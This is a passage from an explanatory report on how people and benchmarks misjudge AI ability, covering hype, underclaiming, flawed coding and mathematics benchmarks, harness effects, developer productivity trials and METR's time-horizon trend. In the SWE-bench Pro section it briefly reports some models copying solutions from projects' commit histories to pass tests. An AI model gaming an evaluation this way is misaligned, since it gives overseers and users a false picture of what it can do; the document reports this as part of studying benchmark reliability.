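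GPT-4 matched expectations best at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569 compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other at that threshold. The researchers also took the expectations from a small language model they had trained on the survey, not directly from people.

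### Do the findings hold for newer systems?

Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what GPT-4o would choose when it acted on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that ratings of an AI system fell by about 30 points when it missed a person who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. Both results are consistent with projection, but in the second, the miss itself affected ratings more than how odd it looked.

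A more recent experiment does not fit so well. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder tasks. People used the tool less when it made more mistakes, but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, mistakes on easier tasks did not reduce use significantly more than mistakes on harder ones. One possible reason is that they measured use rather than belief, and people may keep using a tool whose mistakes puzzle them. Dreyfuss and Raux had also found that difficulty mattered less after failures than after successes. So far there is good evidence that projection distorts what people believe about a system, but less evidence that it changes how much they use one.

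### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Projection is misleading because the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Dreyfuss and Raux quote, summed it up as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

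Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these feel effortless to us even though they require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and we find it hard because we are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor measure of how complicated it is.

Language models process text in chunks rather than single letters, which helps explain why ChatGPT could pass a business-school exam but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such systems as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and notes that small changes in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also cites a field experiment in which AI made management consultants better at some realistic tasks and worse at others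 that looked similar.

As models improve, difficulty for people may become an even worse guide to difficulty for models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) examined a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, on questions from a mathematics competition. It used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate something from a model's internal activity, to estimate how hard each question was for the model. As the model's reasoning effort increased, these estimates corresponded less and less to how hard the questions were for human contestants. Some of this divergence may be an artefact, because the probes also became worse at predicting the model's success.

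### Who gains from exaggeration

Companies have an interest in high expectations, because investors pay for future profits and customers often can't test a product properly until they have bought it. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, calls "AI" a marketing term, as Bender does. Coyne adds that many of the companies' claims about what their products can do now are really about what they might do later.

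Demonstrations can make a model look more capable than it is without containing anything strictly false. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat aloud about drawings and objects as someone moved them around in front of a camera. Google acknowledged that its staff had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its replies and the delays for the video. Viewers who took the video literally would have overestimated how well Gemini could follow events as they happened.

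The press can exaggerate even careful research. Words such as "learn", "read" and "understand" cover many different abilities, and Brooks calls them *suitcase words*, a term he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Researchers may claim only that a program does one narrow kind of reading, but Brooks complains that this qualification gets lost once a university press office and then journalists repeat the claim. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" as an example. It notes that programs could do well on many of the tests behind such claims by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without learning the skill the tests were meant to measure.

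In 2017, Brooks gave the example of a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could do that would also know that nobody can eat a Frisbee, but the program would not. The example is now out of date, because language models that accept images can answer questions like whether a Frisbee is edible. It is still a mistake to infer one ability from another without checking.

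Brooks also warns against treating future technology as magic, because people who imagine it without limits can't be proved wrong. He adds that films often introduce one new invention into an otherwise unchanged world, whereas real societies adapt as a technology develops. His examples of slow adoption come from factories, where he regularly saw decades-old equipment.

He is equally suspicious of people who assume that rapid growth will continue. Storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the largest iPhone had 256. Growth stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough for almost anyone's music collection.

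Brooks also warns against underestimating technology. The first error on his list is the subject of *Amara's law*, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which began in 1978 as a way to drop bombs accurately. It disappointed its military users for years and was nearly cancelled several times. Today it guides aircraft and helps keep electricity grids synchronised, uses its designers had not planned for.

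Amara's law is a useful warning, but it is too vague for forecasting because the short run has no defined end. Examples of it are also easy to find among technologies that eventually succeeded. Brooks acknowledges that people don't underestimate every technology in the long run, although he thinks they probably do underestimate AI.

Coyne's brief relies on a similar pattern, the *hype cycle*, in which excitement about a technology rises far above what it can do and then collapses. She puts AI near the peak and compares it with internet companies in the late 1990s. The crash that followed showed that investors had paid too much for many of those companies, but the internet became more important than most people had expected. Her comparison is a good reason for public bodies to buy carefully, but it is weak evidence that AI will achieve little.

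Her practical advice does not depend on the comparison. She suggests that buyers ask whether independent evaluations exist, test the product on their own work before committing, check whether a simpler change without AI would do, and work out what would happen if the tool failed.

### Failures that outlive the systems

Coyne also writes that machine learning has proved less effective at tasks that need nuanced judgement. The articles she cites in that passage date from 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The claim may still be true of some tasks, but those articles can't show that it was true in 2026.

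Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, showed that language researchers often made this kind of mistake. One of his examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading material to a reading test. The material did not fool people, but the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the altered test, which halved the error rate. Bowman still found later papers citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

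He also looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which was released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Anyone reading such papers would compare the successes of the latest systems with the failures of older ones, and might wrongly conclude that the successes were not real.

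Bowman thinks that researchers, reacting to hype, often understate what models can do. They have seen so many impressive test scores followed by disappointment that they have become suspicious of good results. Some may also hope to discourage companies from using harmful systems. He argues that understatement can backfire. If a company finds that a program sorts job applications well enough for its purposes, and researchers tell it that the program does not understand language, it will be less inclined to believe them when they warn that the program discriminates against women. He also worries that society will not prepare for powerful AI if researchers deny that there has been progress. He accepts that hype is a serious problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media.

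As a remedy, he proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He asks less of people who report successes because developers will repeat those tests on new models anyway, while they have little reason to go back to old failures.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined the problem on a much larger scale, identifying 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. Where possible, it compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the tests took place. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. That gap is about 1.3 times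 the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

That figure probably overstates how out of date researchers were. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because fewer than a fifth of the papers they could read in full gave them. Among the 746 papers that included test dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers who reported dates may have been unusually careful in other ways too, but part of the larger gap may still come from poor record-keeping.

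Users can now also give many models access to tools or let them reason at length before answering, which can greatly change the results and was hardly an issue when Bowman wrote. Of the papers on such models that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full, only about 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Researchers also often test a company's cheaper models. Members of the public do much the same if they try a free chatbot once and judge all of AI by it.

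Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. They imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, is tested without reasoning or web search and does badly at diagnosis. The abstract might read "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper might shorten that to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Brooks describes journalists exaggerating successes by leaving out the same kind of detail.

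Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so their figures don't show how many of the reported failures would disappear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. It sensibly notes that an old study can still be good evidence about what happened at the time, and that only claims about present ability need updating.

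### Can one person make both mistakes?

The American public expects less benefit from AI than AI experts do, but more disruption to work. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The survey does not show who is right, and experts who work on AI have a personal interest in its success.

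The same person can also overrate AI in one way and underrate it in another, as the participants who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics scores did. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI systems' performance relative to their own and expected a system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". Participants apparently saw the AI do well on hard problems and trusted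 it on easy ones too.

People may also trust a chatbot's answers too much while expecting too little change in what chatbots can do. A lawyer might rely on a chatbot's summary of a contract without checking it, and also assume that chatbots will be no better at reading contracts in five years. Dreyfuss and Raux offer some theoretical support for this with a mathematical model in which people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI either use it for everything or not at all. As the technology improves, they start using it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that people do better. But this result comes from a model, and none of these experiments asked participants how quickly they expected AI to improve. To find out how common this combination is, researchers would have to test how much people trust today's answers and ask the same people what they expect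 of later systems.

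## Do test scores overstate or understate what AI can do?

Researchers can avoid some of the errors in popular impressions by giving every system the same tasks and counting the right answers. But a benchmark score also depends on whether the tasks are sound, whether the system has been exposed to them before, and how the testers set up the system. These factors can raise or lower a score, and sometimes they do both on the same benchmark.

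### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI programming after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a bug report or change request that a programmer had already resolved. The model gets the report or request, along with the code from before the programmer changed it, and has to write its own change. To succeed, it must pass every one of a set of tests it has not seen, which check that the problem is solved and that nothing else has broken.

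By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of the problems.

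In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the request, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the models had not been asked to do. In one case, the original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the models included only one.

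The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, and all the others were sound, the highest score possible without such knowledge would be about 84%. Slow progress around 80% was therefore poor evidence that the models had stopped improving, because scores had hardly any room left to rise.

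OpenAI also looked for *contamination*, meaning that a model had seen the test material during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their repairs. In one case, Gemini gave the exact line numbers of the repair after being given only the problem's identification number. Contamination is hard to prevent when the projects are public and developers train models on public code.

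Contamination can hide the effect of a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an "edit_only" setting that the problem description did not explicitly include. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software might have added such a setting. An equally good programmer without that memory would probably have failed. Contamination and faulty tests affect different models by different amounts, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct the scores.

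### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, working five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1%.

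Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. By their count, then, about a quarter of the tasks had faults likely to make a good solution fail, which would leave about 75% that a model could pass legitimately. The best model scored 80.3%, so either models passed some of the faulty tasks through guesses or prior knowledge of what the tests required, or the engineers were too quick to call a task broken.

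The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

An independent auditor reached a result similar to OpenAI's. This matters because OpenAI's own models compete on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%, which is close to OpenAI's count when the tasks that are too easy are left out.

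### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private, which makes contamination less likely but also means that few outsiders can spot mistakes. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

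According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings much the same. Correcting an answer key would have roughly that effect. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems loses about nine points, while one that can solve 10% loses about one. The better model still ranks first, but the benchmark understates its lead.

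The grading software can be wrong as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 got no credit for a problem they had solved, because of a fault in the grader. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark and had only about 50 problems, so each problem was worth about two percentage points.

Limits on time and attempts also lower scores. Epoch AI makes a model answer once it has used 660,000 *tokens* (pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) and stops any single calculation after 30 seconds. It usually counts one attempt. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. Six is the better figure for someone who needs a reliable assistant, but a mathematician who can check the answers and try again may get eight.

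FrontierMath could also have favoured OpenAI, which paid for its development and has access to many of the problems and solutions. At the time of those runs, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch had held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI had. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that OpenAI's access raised the score.

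### What a harness does

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the question or the current state of a game, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Products such as ChatGPT also have one. The choice of harness is part of elicitation, and it can matter more than the difference between two models.

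The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize, which makes the games, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

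With the lower-scoring Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history instead of dropping parts of it. The two best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap is even larger at the same "high" setting, with 54.8% for Standard and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

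OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a motive to look for settings that raise its models' scores, but it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT, so they were not designed just for these puzzles. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed how much the settings matter.

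Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of its capability at these games, because the Provider Adapter harness brings out more of what it can do. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, so Astra's 62.7% is better for comparing it with rivals. Many reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large gain of about 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

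The human baseline needs the same care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but this does not mean that every person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

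### Tidy tasks and lenient graders

Even a benchmark with no errors can overstate how useful a system is. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers, repeats a well-known objection to GPT-4's high marks in a bar exam, which is that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. An exam question contains the relevant facts and has an accepted answer, whereas a client may leave out an important fact or want something other than what they first asked for.

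Early experiments on programming had the same weakness. In one, programmers with an AI assistant were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that the task was unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The programmers could also see the tests they had to pass.

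Automatic graders may accept work that a colleague would send back. Becker and colleagues gave tasks from real projects to agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A grader that checks only functionality would pass such work, but the project's maintainers would have to finish it first.

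The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses a stricter standard. Human judges compare an agent's work on 240 freelance projects with that of the professionals who were paid for them, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At publication, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while models did far better on most coding benchmarks. Later agents may score much higher on the index.

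### Do programmers finish sooner?

To study how AI affects real work, Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, recruited 16 experienced programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. The programmers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

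Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for the programmers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

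Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Many said it did not know the unwritten habits of their projects, which they knew well. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or on code a programmer had never seen.

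METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% range of 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the data, estimates that AI saved about 6% of the time overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on context.

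METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR also had trouble measuring time when people worked on something else while an agent was busy. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

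### From more code to finished software

A company's records avoid the problem of refusals but have other problems. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The chief measured output in *pull requests*, sets of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the code. The records cover 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

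The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 programmers with enough data to analyse, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests each to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after they began using AI with the change among programmers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its former level. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the programmers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

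The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer had to deal with about twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking and covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would not count faults that nobody had noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

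The age of the code mattered too. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, used projects that averaged ten years old. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect from lines of code to the software that users receive. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work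 alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when a product is ready. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. A value of zero means that extra code is useless without more human work to go with it, and higher values mean that code can replace that work more easily. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. If code and human work have equal weight, which is an assumption made here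 only for illustration, their kind of model gives

*Y* = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the human work that turns it into a product, and *Y* is finished output, all equal to 1 at the start. Doubling *C* alone raises *Y* to 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26, while doubling both inputs doubles the output.

Rare errors are one reason the human work is hard to reduce. A model that gets 98% of code changes right scores 98% on a test, but a team that accepts 50 of its changes without checking has only about a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) that all of them are sound. The model saves time writing the code, but to find any bad changes, somebody still has to read all 50 or build an automatic check that can be trusted to catch them.

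Counting releases may understate the benefit, because each release can contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in three of them, but hardly at all in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

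### Medicine, biology and research

Similar gaps appear outside programming. CFG describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case reports. They were right 74% of the time unaided and 76% with an AI system's help, while the system alone scored 90%. The doctors did not use the system well, so they missed much of what it could do. The test was also simpler than clinical practice, because somebody had already examined each patient and written down the findings.

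Language models had already done well on written biology tests by the summer of 2025, when Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models of that time, and the other had only the internet. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all the core tasks. Those numbers are far too small to show that AI made people worse, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the result is evidence against the idea that models that do well on written tests would turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

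Open-ended research has no answer key, so someone has to judge the quality of the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the agents would have been rated much more highly by a benchmark that scored only whether their programs ran than they were by those researchers.

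### Old models in new studies

Defenders of AI often reply that field studies are out of date by the time they are read. A company can publish a benchmark score on the day it releases a model, but a trial needs participants and months of work and analysis. METR measured its 19% slowdown with AI tools from February to June 2025. People who cite it in late 2026 to show that AI slows programmers down are making the mistake Bowman described, treating an old system's failure as a current one. METR itself thinks AI was likely helping programmers more by early 2026.

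The reply is strong against any particular figure, but weaker against the finding that gains shrink on the way to a finished product. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With all three generations of tools, the figures were 180% and 30%. Better tools led to more finished software, but the gap between the increases in commits and releases widened. Better models also would not give people more time to use apps.

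Better models could relieve some of the bottlenecks, most likely in code review. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed more pull requests than people did. Programmers can release more of what they write if AI reviewers catch the faults that human reviewers used to catch. Otherwise, the firm will find out later, when faults reach customers or someone has to change code that no person has read closely. The firm's records stop in April 2026, which is too early to tell whether AI reviewers catch those faults.

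## How far can a trend be trusted against a present shortfall?

Any finding about what AI cannot do describes systems as they were on a particular date. People who expect rapid progress therefore argue that the size of a shortfall matters less than how fast it is shrinking.

Their best example is ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025. The best score had reached 84.6% by February 2026, and OpenAI published a self-reported score of 95.0% in September. The 3.0% score was a good argument that AI could not handle unfamiliar problems, but it was out of date about nine months later.

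The same scores show how careless extrapolation goes wrong. They rose by about nine points a month from May to February, a pace that would have taken them to 148% by September. Progress on one set of puzzles also did not carry over fully to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July under the official harness. To extend a trend by years, forecasters need a measure that doesn't stop at 100% and means much the same for weak systems as for strong ones.

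### From task lengths to a trend

The best-known attempt at such a measure is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that people often share METR's chart of time horizons to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers.

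METR starts with self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. Tasks in the original set took humans between one second and 16 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed.

It then runs each model on every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of that time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours.

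Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is S-shaped and can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. If horizons double at regular intervals, the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time *D*. A model released *d* days after one with a horizon of *h*<sub>0</sub> should then have a horizon of

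*h* = *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*d*/*D*</sup>

For models from 2019 to early 2025, *D* was about seven months, and this exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work by itself, as many assume. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so somebody who knew the project well might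 finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### Half the time is not most of the time

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a success curve with a gentle slope (β of about 0.58), on which the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how a model will do on work where mistakes have serious consequences.

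The two horizons can also grow at different rates for a while. In the LessWrong post collection *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 three and a half months after GPT-5, the best 50% horizon had roughly doubled, but the 80% horizon had barely changed.

METR finds that the two trends are very similar over longer periods. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours. That estimate comes from a revised set of tasks, and the individual estimates are uncertain, so the apparent stall in late 2025 may have been mostly noise.

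### Checking the trend against a later model

METR published its trend in March 2025. A forecaster could then have extended it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February and which has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after that model, on 5 February 2026. With METR's doubling time of 207 days, the forecast would have been

60 × 2<sup>346/207</sup> ≈ 191 minutes

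or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly four, because progress had been much faster than the trend.

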